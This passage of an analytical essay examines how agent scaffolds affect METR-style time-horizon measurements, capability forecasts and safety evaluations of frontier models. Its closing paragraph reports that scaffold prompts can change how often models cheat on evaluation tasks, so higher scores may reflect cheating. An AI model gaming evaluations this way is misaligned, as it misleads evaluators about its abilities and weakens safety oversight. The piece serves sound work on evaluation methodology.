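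The third possibility is that models and scaffolds improve each other. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and then adapt Claude Code to what Claude does well. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which would fit this, though their data can't establish the cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the new model and an updated Codex scaffold together completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the existing product. That is a gain in speed rather than task length, and METR's results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show no advantage in time horizon from using the developer's own scaffold. Joint development hasn't tied Astra to Codex, since the makers of the coding agent Devin report in the same announcement that it achieved record results on their internal tests in their own scaffold.

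All three effects can occur at once. An old model may gain from a planning scaffold, while its successor may plan without one. The successor may also be good enough to benefit from a team of subagents that would have made the old model perform worse.

### Forecasts based on one scaffold

If better scaffolds multiply every model's horizon by the same amount, forecast milestones arrive earlier but the growth rate stays the same. With a doubling time of 129 days, a scaffold that triples every horizon brings each milestone forward by about 204 days. If scaffolds help newer models more than older ones, as developing models and scaffolds together would imply, horizons are growing faster than the chart shows.

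Absorption has the opposite effect. An old model might have a horizon of one hour with a simple scaffold and four hours with an elaborate one, while a new model reaches four hours with either. A chart based on the simple scaffold would show a fourfold improvement, but people who already used the elaborate scaffold could not complete longer tasks with the new model. They would gain only a simpler and perhaps cheaper way to do the same tasks.

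Forecasters' recent errors about models have been larger than any plausible error about scaffolds. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by early March the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had made this forecast look much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near Cotra's 80th percentile.

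Time horizons may be shorter on real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Both companies can build whatever scaffolds they like, so a poor scaffold is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because Naam infers the METR horizons from a general index of capability, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Work inside a company also depends on knowledge that METR's self-contained tasks deliberately leave out.

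### Safety evaluations that use one scaffold

For a safety evaluation, the highest ability someone could get from a model matters more than its average performance. After release, anyone with access to the model can try different scaffolds, and only one has to work. A result with one scaffold shows that the model can do at least that much. Starace notes that this is why METR treated the figures in its original paper on time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

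METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much a missed scaffold could matter. METR extrapolated OpenAI's progress to a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered horizons of up to about 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. A scaffold that made the horizon 1.5 times as long would raise the worst case to about that limit, and one that made it 4.5 times as long would raise it to about 60 hours. METR tried two other scaffolds, which did worse, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. Anthropic's Mythos Preview exceeded 13 hours that April, but the forecast covered only OpenAI's models.

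If scaffolds mainly bring out ability a model already has, evaluators should try several and report the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend for measuring a system's maximum ability. They may also have to repeat the evaluation for the same model when a much better scaffold appears. If new models learn to do what scaffolds do, a simple scaffold should become a more reliable guide to a model's ability over time, but Starace's results for Opus are a reason not to assume this. If companies develop models and scaffolds together, an evaluator needs the company's own scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

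METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so a higher score with a new scaffold may reflect more cheating rather than more ability. Evaluators would have to check the successful runs for cheating with every scaffold they try, and METR's evaluations already take at least one to two weeks with a single scaffold.
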